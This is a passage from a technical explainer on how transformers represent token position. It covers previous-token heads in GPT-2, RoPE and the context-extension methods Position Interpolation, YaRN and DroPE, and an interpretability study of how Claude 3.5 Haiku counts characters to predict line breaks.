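| Tangent | 0 | −0.042 | −0.084 | −0.125 |

The tangent score, $-\sin(\omega(i-j))$, is the rotation formula with its peak moved a quarter turn ahead, to tokens that the mask hides. A cosine is flat at its peak and steepest a quarter turn away, so the score gap between the previous token and the one before it is about 48 times as large as with a rotation onto the previous position. Multiplying the scores by 55 before the softmax then gives the previous token 10 times the attention weight of the one before it. Yedidia makes the same argument geometrically, saying that token content leaks into the position directions, so a head that relied on the flat peak would often pick the wrong neighbour.

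On a pure circle, the score from the tangent rises again further back and peaks 112 tokens before the current one. The climb of the helix can fix this. If the head also adds 0.01 to the score for each step along the axis, the previous token still scores higher than every token before it.

The dip at the current token comes from content, because the head gives lower scores to tokens that resemble the current one. When a word occurs twice in a row, the previous token also gets a lower score, so the head makes mistakes.

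L4H11 works differently from L2H2 and L3H3. In those two heads, the second-strongest offset gets on average a third as much attention as the previous token, while in L4H11 it gets a hundredth as much. L4H11's raw scores have a bright line at the previous token instead of a dark one at the current token, and averaging the position curve at its layer in groups of ten did the head little harm. Yedidia believes it combines what the messier early heads wrote to the residual stream. If so, L4H11, the cleanest previous-token head in GPT-2 small, also depends least on sliding a position curve.

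Yedidia also showed that later parts of the model use L4H11's output. When prompted to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", GPT-2 predicted "turtle" after "ninja" with 99 per cent probability. He changed L4H11's attention so that "pirate" appeared to follow "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model then predicted "pirate" with 65 per cent probability and "turtle" with 26 per cent. Without the doubling, the predictions changed little, perhaps because the early heads supply the same information.

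Later work is consistent with the view that early heads are imprecise and write position into the residual stream. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies five positional heads in layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2 and describes them as re-encoding the current token's position. It also finds that L1H0, one of Yedidia's early previous-token heads, gives the previous token only 18 per cent of its attention on repeated random text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses GPT-2's position table as its positional matrix. The table is exact at the input, but Yedidia's results indicate that heads in layer 2 already read a different helix.

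GPT-2's main previous-token heads therefore don't follow the idealised account, in which a head rotates each position vector onto the preceding one. The tangent account still uses a fixed linear comparison along a curve, but Yedidia inferred it from the pattern of scores, not from the weights. A more direct test would restrict L2H2's QK matrix to the three dimensions of the layer-2 helix and measure how close the result is to a rotation, and by what angle.

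### RoPE supplies the rotation

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced RoPE, which builds the rotation into every attention head. The survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) describes it as multiplying by sine waves where the original transformer adds them, and the shift matrix in *CAPE* (2021) has the same structure. RoPE splits the $d_h$ dimensions of each query and key into pairs and turns pair $m$ by the angle $\theta_m$ for every token of position. Writing $q^{(m)}$ and $k^{(m)}$ for the pairs, the score is

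$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{m=1}^{d_h/2} \big|q_i^{(m)}\big|\,\big|k_j^{(m)}\big|\cos\!\big(\theta_m(i-j)-\phi_{ij}^{(m)}\big), \qquad \theta_m = 10000^{-2(m-1)/d_h}$$

Here $\phi_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the angle from the query pair to the key pair before RoPE rotates them. *Rotary Embeddings*, an explanation by the open research group EleutherAI, shows that the rotation angle must grow by the same amount with every token if the score is to depend on position only through the distance between tokens.

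The model no longer has to learn a curve or find it in the residual stream, but it still has to learn the starting angles $\phi$ and the lengths of the pairs. For a previous-token head, the key should be the query rotated forward by the angle for one token, so that $\phi^{(m)} = \theta_m$ in every pair. The queries and keys should also be nearly the same for every token. In a head without bias terms, a constant vector can only come from a component that all tokens share.

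The lengths of the query and key vectors in each pair of dimensions determine how much that pair's rotation speed affects the attention score. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so its cosine is 0.46 lower for a token next to the target than for the target itself. But 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns, so a head that used only this pair would give a token 44 places from the target a cosine of 0.9998 and could mistake it for the target. With 256 dimensions per head, as in Google's Gemma 7B, the next pair turns by 0.93 radians per token and is almost half a turn out of step at that distance, so using both pairs cancels such false matches.

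Su and colleagues listed the decay of attention scores with distance as an advantage of RoPE. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues dispute this in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024). They prove that for any query and any distance, some key makes the score peak at exactly that distance. They also show that with random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* finds some decay when heads use only slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, but much less than an explicit distance penalty produces.

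### What heads in Gemma 7B do

Barbero's group measured the length of every coordinate pair in the query and key vectors of Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotations. Most of the length is in the pairs that rotate slowest. Heads with much of their length in the fastest pairs were positional, and in the first layer these include a previous-token head and a diagonal head, in which each token attends to itself. The diagonal head's purpose is unclear, and the researchers suggest it may be a flaw of training. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found the same concentration in slow pairs and another diagonal head that uses fast ones.

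Barbero and colleagues also checked how closely these heads match the ideal construction. The attention score can't exceed the length of the query times the length of the key, and it reaches that limit only if the two vectors line up after rotation. For the diagonal heads, the score is mostly 70 to 90 per cent of the limit. For the previous-token head, it is only 18 to 45 per cent over seven tokens, but the previous token's score is still at least 10 higher than the current token's, so softmax gives the previous token more than 20,000 times the weight. An approximate rotation is therefore enough to separate the two tokens sharply.

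A single head can't attend by relative offset without a position signal. If a text consists of a start marker and the same word twice, a first-layer head receives identical inputs for the two copies, so it can't give either one more than half of its attention. Several layers together can overcome this limit, as GPT-2's early heads do with the help of the causal mask.

A head can also use both rotation and token content. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker. Its fast pairs pick out the previous token, and one slow pair favours the start marker. This pair turns only about a quarter of a circle over 8,000 tokens, so its contribution hardly depends on distance. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) describes slow pairs as carrying long-range position, while Barbero and colleagues think they mainly carry meaning.

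To test the role of each speed, the researchers trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with some of the rotations switched off. Perplexity on held-out text was:

| Rotations kept | Wikipedia | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest three quarters | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |

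The fastest quarter of the pairs alone recovers most of the benefit of RoPE, which supports the idea that precise local offsets matter. But removing that quarter loses almost none of the benefit. The fastest remaining pair turns by about 0.1 radians per token, so neighbours differ by only 0.005 in cosine. These models must either magnify such small differences or find the previous token in another way, and the experiment doesn't show which. The last three rows differ so little that repeating the training runs could change their order.

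In RoPE models, the rotation is built into the architecture, and Gemma's positional heads clearly use it. It is less certain that they rely on it alone, because earlier layers also write position information into the residual stream, and Barbero and colleagues' measurements don't separate the two sources.

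## Extending the context window by remapping positions

GPT-2's position table ends at position 1,023, so the model has no vector for any later token. RoPE can compute a rotation for any position, but models that use it also fail on texts longer than those they trained on. Meta trained LLaMA 7B on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, measured its perplexity on books as 7.20 at that length and more than 1,000 at 4,096 tokens, about as bad as an untrained model. Most remedies give the extra tokens positions within the range used in training.

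### Stretching a table of position vectors

The simplest case is the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, treats each as a token, and learns a position vector for each place in the grid. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-pixel square image has 14 × 14 patches and a 384-pixel one has 24 × 24. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) describes how to fill the larger grid by interpolation. A patch 60 per cent of the way across the large image gets a mixture of the vectors nearest to that point in the small one.

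Image classifiers with learned position tables lose little accuracy on larger images, even without further training. In *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers* (2021), accuracy falls from 72.2 to 71.2 per cent for the smallest DeiT model and from 81.8 to 79.7 per cent for the largest. The method of interpolation matters when training continues on the larger images. Interpolating between two vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, and accuracy drops by more than 6 per cent unless the method roughly preserves length.

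Stretching a learned position table can also reduce a model's accuracy. Hiera, a vision transformer, restricts attention in some layers to small windows of the image, and its learned table repeats the same pattern in every window. *Window Attention is Bugged* (2023) traces a loss of accuracy on larger images to interpolation, which stretches the repeated pattern while the windows stay the same size, so the two no longer line up. The paper's fix is to learn one table for the window and another for the whole image, then repeat the first and stretch only the second.

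The same problem would affect text. If GPT-2's table were four times as long and traced the same helix, one old step along the curve would cover four tokens. A head that finds the previous token by rotating position vectors one old step would then find the token four places back.

### Position Interpolation

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to RoPE. They rescale the position index instead of a table of vectors. If $L$ is the training length and $L'$ the new length, pair $m$ of a query or key at position $i$ turns by

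$$\theta_m\, i\,\frac{L}{L'} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \theta_m\, i$$

With $L = 2{,}048$ and $L' = 8{,}192$, position 6,000 becomes 1,500 and position 6,001 becomes 1,500.25. Fractional positions work because a rotation can have any angle. No two tokens are now more than 2,048 apart, but neighbours are only 0.25 apart.

The slow pairs need this remapping. Each head in LLaMA 7B has 64 pairs. Over 2,048 tokens, the fastest makes 326 full turns, so it has already been through every angle many times. The slowest turns by only 14 degrees, and 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn. At 8,192 tokens the slowest pair would reach 54 degrees, far outside its training range. Newer models also have pairs that never complete a turn in pretraining. *CoPE* (2026) counts 29 of 64, and the RoPE formula gives the same number for Llama 3 8B.

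Chen and colleagues explain the collapse by the form of the attention score, which is a sum of waves that depend on the distance between two tokens. Training constrains this sum only at the distances in the training data. When they fitted such sums to random points between −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048, the fitted curves could exceed 8,000 at longer distances. The scores in a real attention head may grow much less, because fitting random points is a harsher exercise than training a language model.

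Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, studied attention heads in trained models, mainly Llama 3 8B. A head's queries form one tight cluster and its keys another, on roughly opposite sides of the origin, so most scores are negative. The first token has an unusually short key, so its score is close to zero. This is higher than most other tokens' scores, which makes the first token the attention sink. Beyond the training length, the rotations spread the clusters until they overlap, and other tokens start to score higher than the first. In the same model, Dong and colleagues found that the attention score of the initial tokens is 0.467 within the context window, 0.1 just beyond it, and 0.005 between 1.5 and 2 times its length.

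Position Interpolation prevents most of the collapse. At 8,192 tokens, it lowers LLaMA 7B's perplexity on books from over 1,000 to 16.10 without any training. Perplexity falls to 7.12 after 200 steps of fine-tuning and to 6.95 after 1,000 steps, which is lower than the original model's score at 2,048 tokens. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model could retrieve a five-digit number hidden in filler text. After 200 steps, the interpolated model could find the number anywhere in 8,192 tokens. Fine-tuning without interpolation extended this range only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens in 10,000 steps.

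Remapping positions makes neighbouring tokens hard to tell apart, because the cosine between the rotations of adjacent tokens in the fastest pair rises from $\cos(1) = 0.54$ to $\cos(0.25) = 0.97$. A previous-token head that uses this pair now gives the token $r$ places back a score of $\cos(r/4 - 1)$, so its peak moves from the previous token, which scores 0.73, to the token four back, which scores 1. Fine-tuning has to correct the offset and sharpen the peak.

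Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short paragraphs, fell from 76.1 per cent to 73.2 at a window of 8,192 tokens and 64.7 at 32,768. Chen and colleagues suspect that this test requires close attention to word order. But the 8,192-token model scored 75.5 when they fine-tuned it on a different dataset, so blurred positions may explain only part of the loss.

### Treating slow and fast pairs differently

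The slow pairs need rescaling and the fast ones don't. In June 2023 a developer known as bloc97 posted a method on Reddit that spreads the change unevenly. NTK-aware scaling, named after neural tangent kernel theory, raises the base of the RoPE frequencies from $b$ to

$$b' = b\, s^{\,d_h/(d_h-2)}, \qquad s = L'/L$$

For LLaMA 7B and $s = 4$, the base increases from 10,000 to about 40,900. The fastest pair rotates at the same speed as before, the slowest slows down by a factor of exactly four, and the others slow down by factors in between.

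Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, point out that this leaves some slow pairs outside their training range. They sort the pairs by $r_m$, the number of full turns that pair $m$ makes within the training length, and set the new speed to

$$\theta_m' = \theta_m\left(\gamma_m + \frac{1-\gamma_m}{s}\right), \qquad \gamma_m = \frac{r_m - 1}{31}$$

with $\gamma_m$ held between 0 and 1. Pairs that make less than one turn slow down by the full factor, as in Position Interpolation. Pairs that make more than 32 turns don't change. The limits of 1 and 32 are values that worked well for Llama models. In LLaMA 7B they leave 17 pairs unchanged, slow 23 fully and put 24 on the ramp between. For a fourfold extension, the methods multiply the speeds by these factors:

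| Pair | Full turns in 2,048 tokens | Position Interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 326 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | 33 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 33 | 3.3 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 49 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

NTK-aware scaling can rotate a pair of dimensions further than it rotated in training. Pair 49 turned by up to 2.05 radians in training, but with NTK-aware scaling it would reach 2.85 radians at 8,192 tokens. YaRN keeps it within 2.05.

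YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by a constant, about 1.3 for a fourfold extension, because attention spreads more thinly when more tokens compete. Without this constant the method is called NTK-by-parts. Peng and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B sixteenfold with each method, fine-tuned for 400 steps and ran standard short-text benchmarks:

| Method | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
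| Original model | 51.0 | 77.8 | 35.7 |
| Position Interpolation | 44.8 | 70.2 | 25.9 |
| NTK-aware | 47.4 | 73.9 | 27.7 |
| NTK-by-parts | 48.5 | 76.6 | 32.7 |
| YaRN | 48.1 | 77.2 | 30.0 |

Position Interpolation does worst on all three, as expected if it blurs neighbouring positions. The constant brings no clear gain here, though it lowers perplexity on long texts.

Position Interpolation works surprisingly well given the blurring, and *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) offers an explanation. A pair with speed $\theta$ orders distances unambiguously up to $\pi/\theta$ tokens. Dividing the speed by four makes this range four times as wide and the resolution four times as coarse. The wider range is worth the lost resolution if the relevant distances in a longer text are stretched versions of those in a shorter one. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie find that natural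 language approximately meets this condition, and that Qwen2.5-1.5B relies mostly on slow pairs. The stretching does not apply to the previous token, which is one token away in a text of any length.

### What is being remapped

Interpolating a learned position table produces new position vectors on or near the old curve. RoPE stores no position vectors. Before any fine-tuning, the methods above change only the function that converts a token's position into 64 rotation angles, leaving the embeddings and weights unchanged.

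Those angles trace a path as the position increases, though it isn't a path in the residual stream. Position Interpolation follows the trained part of this path in smaller steps. At position 6,000, every pair has the angle it had at position 1,500 in training. Under YaRN, the fastest pair has its usual angle for position 6,000, while the slowest has its angle for 1,500. Each angle is within the range covered in training, but no training position had this combination. So only Position Interpolation puts new positions on the trained path. YaRN's better results suggest that correct local distances matter more than combinations of angles seen in training.

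The residual stream also contains a curve, because the layers write position into it. Remapping the angles should move tokens along this curve too.

### Interpolating positional vectors in hidden layers

Dong and colleagues tested this by continuing to train TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with RoPE, on 50 billion tokens in several versions, including one that kept RoPE and one with no position signal. All versions had a window of 2,048 tokens. They averaged over texts to get a positional vector for every position and layer.

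After the first layer, only about the first four tokens have distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer, the vectors for all positions are spread out. In a version where each token can attend only to the last 512, the number of distinct vectors grows by 512 with every layer, as it would if positional information spread from the start of the text. The first tokens are the source of this information. In the version without a position signal, Dong and colleagues removed the positional vectors from what heads copy from tokens 1 to 4, and the vectors of later tokens then had a cosine similarity of −0.18 to the originals. When they did the same for tokens 4 to 256, the similarity was 0.91.

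Positional vectors beyond the context window leave the region they occupied in training. For Llama 3 8B at twice its window, their similarity to vectors from within the window is 0.30. When Dong and colleagues doubled the window of the RoPE version with dynamic NTK, a form of NTK-aware scaling that adjusts to the length of the text, the curve stretched. The vector originally at position 2,048 moved to about 4,200, and perplexity stayed at 6.00. With a fourfold extension, it moved to about 7,700, and perplexity rose to 6.78.

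This is only a correlation, but they also intervened on the vectors directly. In the version without a position signal, they subtracted each token's positional vector at layer 4 and added one from a stretched copy of the trained curve, slightly enlarged. The first four tokens kept their own vectors. These are the perplexities on books:

| Model and method | 2K tokens | 4K tokens | 8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
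| No position signal, unchanged | 11.92 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Curve stretched 2 times | 13.54 | 15.58 | – |
| Curve stretched 5 times | 28.15 | 47.65 | 73.79 |
| RoPE with dynamic NTK | 10.17 | 10.45 | 28.58 |

The intervention changes only the positional vectors, and replacing them undoes most of the collapse at 4,096 tokens, which is the most direct evidence for the remapping account. The evidence is weaker at 8,192 tokens, where perplexity is six times the original, and Dong and colleagues chose the settings partly by perplexity. The test also lacks an important control. Giving late tokens familiar positional vectors in the wrong order would show whether the model needs the stretched curve or only vectors it has seen before. The intervention covers only small models without a position signal, so the evidence for RoPE remains correlational.

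### Removing the position encoding

In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) avoid new positions by removing the encoding that produces them, a method they call DroPE. They pretrain a model with RoPE, delete the rotations from every layer, and train briefly at the original length to let the model adapt. The model then has to rely on the causal mask for position. They keep RoPE during most of pretraining because models learn positional attention patterns more slowly without it.

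They object that rescaling has to slow down the slow pairs, which heads that match tokens by content rely on. YaRN therefore shifts these heads' attention at long distances. In their tests, a model extended with YaRN and no fine-tuning had about the same perplexity on long texts as one that ignored everything outside the original window, and neither could retrieve facts from further back.

They also tested half-billion-parameter models at twice the training length on finding one hidden item among many by its key. DroPE succeeded in 41.6 per cent of trials, NTK-aware scaling in 19.4, YaRN in 0.5 and Position Interpolation in none. All these models had the same training budget. DroPE's advantage was smaller in Llama 2 7B, where it averaged 26.08 on three long-text tasks, against 21.88 for NTK-aware scaling and 20.03 for the unmodified model. DroPE also had 20 billion tokens of extra training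 in that comparison. The rescaled models had no fine-tuning, which Position Interpolation and YaRN need for their best results.

DroPE is compatible with the remapping account, since a model without RoPE still has positional vectors that can leave the trained region. But its success is puzzling given other results. Dong and colleagues trained their version without a position signal in almost the same way, by pretraining with RoPE and then continuing without it at the same length, and its perplexity exceeded 1,000 at twice the window. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) also reports that models trained without position encodings fail beyond their training length. Small differences in the recipe, such as the learning rate, may matter a great deal.

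### Current practice

Most developers combine rescaling with further training on long texts. AMD extended Instella-MoE's window from 4K to 64K tokens using a RoPE base of 8 million and YaRN (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). A.X K2 was trained at 32K and then 128K tokens, and a larger YaRN factor alone then extended its window to 256K (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Its developers found that adjusting the base during training gave better retrieval than interpolation alone.

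The context window of the coding model Mellum 2 grew from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, with YaRN in only some layers. In the others, each token attends to a limited number of preceding tokens, so longer texts add no new distances. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces this selective approach to Google's Gemma 3, which used Position Interpolation, and to OLMo 3. In its comparison, a model with unchanged rotations collapsed past 32K tokens, and changing the rotations in every layer disturbed layers that already worked. One would expect this if unseen distances cause the failure.

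DroPE has also been used in larger models. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose training plan removes RoPE before the final phase at a low learning rate. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares DroPE with YaRN after 100 billion tokens of long-text training. On the retrieval benchmark RULER at 64K tokens, the DroPE version scored 85.0 and the YaRN version 76.9, and the developers released the DroPE version. They attribute part of the gap to the model's recurrent layers, which a pure transformer lacks. These layers process tokens in sequence and so carry position information without RoPE.

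## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

Every transformer that generates text gets some information about token position, if only from the causal mask. But the architecture doesn't supply the character count of a line, so a model has to compute it from token lengths. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

### Wrapped text as a test

Many texts that models train on have lines of limited width, such as source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings. To study how a model handles them, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Each line ends at the last word boundary that keeps it within the chosen width. They therefore know the character count and the line width at every token.

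The model has to infer the line width from earlier lines. The width must be at least the length of each line, but less than that line's length with the next word added. In the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters, the first line has 34 characters and would have 42 with the next word, "fathers", so the width is between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters and would have 42 with the next word, "a", so the width must be 40 or 41.

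Claude 3.5 Haiku does about as well as this arithmetic allows. By the third line, it assigns high probability to newlines in the right places, whatever the line width. It would make some mistakes even with a perfect width estimate, because a break also depends on the next word, which the model has to predict. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model performs well because they expect the mechanisms to be cleaner. The tidy geometry they found may therefore be less common in tasks that models do badly.

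### The computation in three steps

One test prompt is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. The prompt ends with the word "called", 42 characters into the line, and the next word is "aluminum." That word needs ten characters, including the space and the full stop, and only eight remain, so the line should break.

Gurnee and colleagues drew an attribution graph for this prediction, a diagram of which sparse features raised or lowered which others on a single prompt. The features came from a crosscoder with 10 million of them. The graph shows three steps:

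1. Early attention heads accumulate token lengths into the character count (42) and, at each newline, into the width of the line that has just ended.
2. Boundary heads compare the count with the width and activate features for the characters remaining (8).
3. Late features combine the characters remaining with the length of the predicted next word (10) and raise the probability of a newline if the word doesn't fit.

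A graph like this covers only one prompt, so the researchers then looked across their whole dataset for the same families of features and the geometry behind them.

### Four descriptions of the count

For the word "called", the graph contained two features that seemed to respond to counts of about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The true count of 42 lies outside the second range, so either the ranges are rough or the model's estimate was a few characters too high. To find the other character-count features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged every feature's activation at each character count and kept the ten whose averages varied smoothly and substantially with the count. The ranges of these features widen at higher counts. At most counts, two of the features are active, and their relative strength indicates where the count lies between them.

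Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 vectors. The first six principal components of these vectors account for 95 per cent of the variance and span what they call the character count subspace. In this subspace, the averages lie along a continuous curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated twist in the other three.

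The last tool was a set of 150 logistic probes, one for each count from 1 to 150, which together use an activation to assign a probability to each count. Like the features, each probe responds to a range of counts, which is consistent with the probes' typical error of 5 characters. Each probe's response falls away from its peak and then rises again further off. This ringing is characteristic of a rippled curve. Six components capture 82 per cent of the variance among the probes' weight vectors, compared with 95 per cent for the average activations. The probes may need extra directions to cancel out other content in individual tokens, which averaging removes.

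The four descriptions concern the same activations and suit different jobs:

| Description | How it gives the count | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sparse features | Which features are active, and how strongly | Finding the mechanism in the first place |
| Six-dimensional subspace | Where the activation falls within it | Removing or changing the count |
| Curve | The nearest point on the curve | Explaining how heads build and compare counts |
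| 150 probes | A probability for each count | Reading the matrices of single heads |

### Why an accurate linear probe doesn't imply a line

The linear probe's $R^2$ of 0.985 is compatible with a magnitude direction, but also with a strongly bent curve such as a half circle. Place the 150 counts evenly around a half circle, with count $i$ at the angle $\pi i/150$. The horizontal coordinate, $\cos(\pi i/150)$, falls steadily from 1 to −1, and the best linear probe uses only that coordinate. Treating $i/150$ as a number $t$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, its score is

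$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t,\cos\pi t)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(t)\,\mathrm{Var}(\cos\pi t)} = \frac{(2/\pi^2)^2}{\tfrac{1}{12}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986$$

A noiseless half circle thus gives almost exactly the score that the probe reached on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The match is a coincidence, since the real curve is more complicated and the real activations are noisy. But the score alone can't distinguish a noisy straight line from a noiseless arc. The probe would be off by about 5 characters in both cases, because of the noise in the first and the bend in the second.

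The high score shows that the two ends of the curve lie far apart, because a full circle would score much lower. The evidence for a curve comes from the 150 average vectors. If they lay on a line, one principal component would hold all their variance.

### Removing the count and changing it

To test whether the model uses this subspace, Gurnee and colleagues first ablated it at a single early layer, and ablated random subspaces of the same size as a baseline. Ablating the counting subspace made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere.

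This selective damage makes it unlikely that the ablation simply disrupted the model. But it doesn't show that the subspace holds a count, because ablating a subspace that only signalled "a newline may come soon" would produce the same result.

In their second test, a patching experiment on the aluminum prompt, the researchers replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count $c$. They did this in three adjacent early layers for the last two tokens, "also" and "called", always giving "also" a count 6 lower than "called" to keep the two consistent. Since "aluminum." takes ten of the 50 characters, the line should break only for counts above 40. The swap changed whether the model predicted a newline, even when the researchers limited it to the six dimensions.

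The swap is better evidence of a count than the ablation is, because different values of $c$ have different effects. However, the published result is for only one prompt. Also, because the swap always moves the activation from one point on the curve to another, it can't show whether later layers read the whole curve or only the direction that the linear probe finds.

Related evidence comes from an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained it to bring its character-count representation closer to an ideal helix, without training on its outputs. Its average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters.

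### Token lengths in the embedding

The token lengths that make up the count are already in the embedding table, where training can store a length in each token's row.

For each token length from 1 to 14 characters, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of that length. The first two principal components of these averages arrange the lengths in a circle, and the third oscillates along it. Together, the three components account for 70 per cent of the variance.

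In layer 0, the crosscoder has features for short, medium and long tokens, and their ranges overlap. Some common tokens activate none of them. The researchers suspect that these tokens have their own features, which also encode their length.

### A counter with one attention head

The simplest counter, a toy version described by Gurnee and colleagues, needs only one attention head. The head gives every token after the newline at the start of the line the same small share of attention, $\alpha$, and gives the rest to the newline, which acts as an attention sink. It copies nothing from the newline, but it copies a vector from every other token. These vectors all point in the same direction, and each has a length proportional to the number of characters in its token. The length of the head's output is therefore proportional to $\alpha$ times the total number of characters since the newline.

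When the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 80 characters, its second line is "new nation, conceived in Liberty, and dedicated to the proposition that all men". If each word forms one token with the space before it, and each comma is a separate token, the line has 15 tokens and 79 characters. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the newline still has 80 per cent of the attention at "conceived", the fourth token, and the output is $0.05 \times 21 = 1.05$. At "men", the newline has 25 per cent and the output is $0.05 \times 79 = 3.95$.

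This counter stops working after $1/\alpha$ tokens, 20 in this example, because no attention remains on the newline. It also encodes the count as a magnitude along one direction, which separates high counts poorly.

Softmax adds to the problem. If the newline has a fixed score that gives it, say, 10 times the weight of any other token, each other token's share after $j$ tokens is $1/(10+j)$, which shrinks as the line grows. The output then rises only from 1.5 at "conceived" to 3.2 at "men", although the character count almost quadruples. For long lines, the output levels off at the average token length. To keep $\alpha$ constant, the newline's score would have to fall with distance by exactly enough to offset the added tokens.

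### Several heads with different offsets

The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku also use the last newline as a sink, but each one covers only part of the line. Gurnee and colleagues describe a layer 0 head $h$ with two numbers, $s_h$ and $r_h$. For the first $s_h$ tokens of a line, the head attends only to the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over at most $r_h$ recent tokens. An attention score that depends on distance, like that of a previous-token head, could produce this pattern.

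The OV matrix turns the pattern into a guess about characters, with a typical token length of about 4:

- While the head attends to the newline, it writes a count of about $4s_h$, since the line can't be much longer than that.
- Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line must have at least $s_h + r_h$ tokens, and the head writes a count of about $4(s_h + r_h)$.
- It then adjusts the guess up or down, depending on whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

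The head mostly counts tokens and converts the count into characters at a standard rate. The adjustment matters because token lengths vary. The average token has about 4.5 characters. At that rate, the 15 tokens of the example line would have 67 or 68 characters, about 11 fewer than they actually have.

Most of these heads also attend more to longer tokens, which brings them a little closer to counting characters directly.

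### Head L0H1 on one line

Gurnee and colleagues work through one head, L0H1, in detail. It attends to the newline for roughly the first 4 tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous 4 to 8. On the example line, its behaviour would be roughly as follows:

| Current token | Tokens since newline | True count | Attention | Count that the head favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | 1 | 3 | Newline | 5–20 |
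| conceived | 4 | 21 | Newline | 5–20 |
| Liberty | 6 | 32 | Newline and recent tokens | Between the two |
| dedicated | 9 | 47 | Recent tokens | About 40, adjusted |
| men | 15 | 79 | Recent tokens | About 40, adjusted |

At the start of the line, the head's output points towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80. This estimate is sensible because attention to the newline means the line has at most about three tokens, which together have around 15 characters and rarely more than 30.

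Once the head no longer attends to the newline, its output defaults to a count of 40 characters, which corresponds to 8 tokens of 5 characters each. The general rule of 4 characters per token is only approximate, as it would give 32. If the head attends to tokens with fewer than 4 characters, its output shifts towards counts of 10 to 35. Tokens with 5 or more characters shift it towards higher counts.

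At "Liberty", the attention is split between the newline and the words, and the output is a weighted mixture of the two guesses.

The last two rows show the limits of L0H1. At "dedicated", the last eight tokens, including "dedicated" itself, have 44 characters, close to the true count of 47. At "men", the last eight tokens have 46 characters, but the true count is 79. L0H1's output is almost the same in both places, so it distinguishes the start of a line from the middle but not the middle from the end. The model needs heads with larger offsets to distinguish the middle from the end.

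### Straight outputs that add up to a curve

Each layer-0 head's output moves almost entirely along one straight line in the counting subspace. L0H1's output, for example, moves from its "short line" value to its "40 characters" value and then stays there. The curve appears only when the outputs of several heads are summed, just as two heads with different weights on the first token would together bend a path of token positions.

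Gurnee and colleagues argue that this division of labour is necessary, because a head's output is a weighted sum of its inputs and can't curve much more than they do. The argument isn't conclusive, because attention weights can change in complicated ways along a line. A single head could trace a curved path by moving its attention among three kinds of token, with a different output direction for each. But the layer-0 heads the researchers measured produce almost straight outputs, so the model seems to rely on summing several heads' outputs.

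Five heads in layer 0, including a previous-token head, do most of the counting. Gurnee and colleagues estimated the character count by adding up the outputs of these heads and taking the count whose probe responded most strongly, which gave an $R^2$ of 0.93. Including heads from layer 1, for 11 in all, raised it to 0.97. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, these scores would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters.

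The layer-1 heads work in a similar way, but they use the rough count from layer 0 as well as the lengths of the tokens they attend to. That count lies on a curve, so their outputs are curved too. The researchers trained probes after each of the first four layers and found that they respond to progressively narrower ranges of counts, which is consistent with each layer sharpening the previous layer's estimate.

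The researchers leave MLPs out of this account because they found that attention heads affect the count four times as much. MLPs would then still produce a fifth of the combined effect and could contribute some of the curvature.

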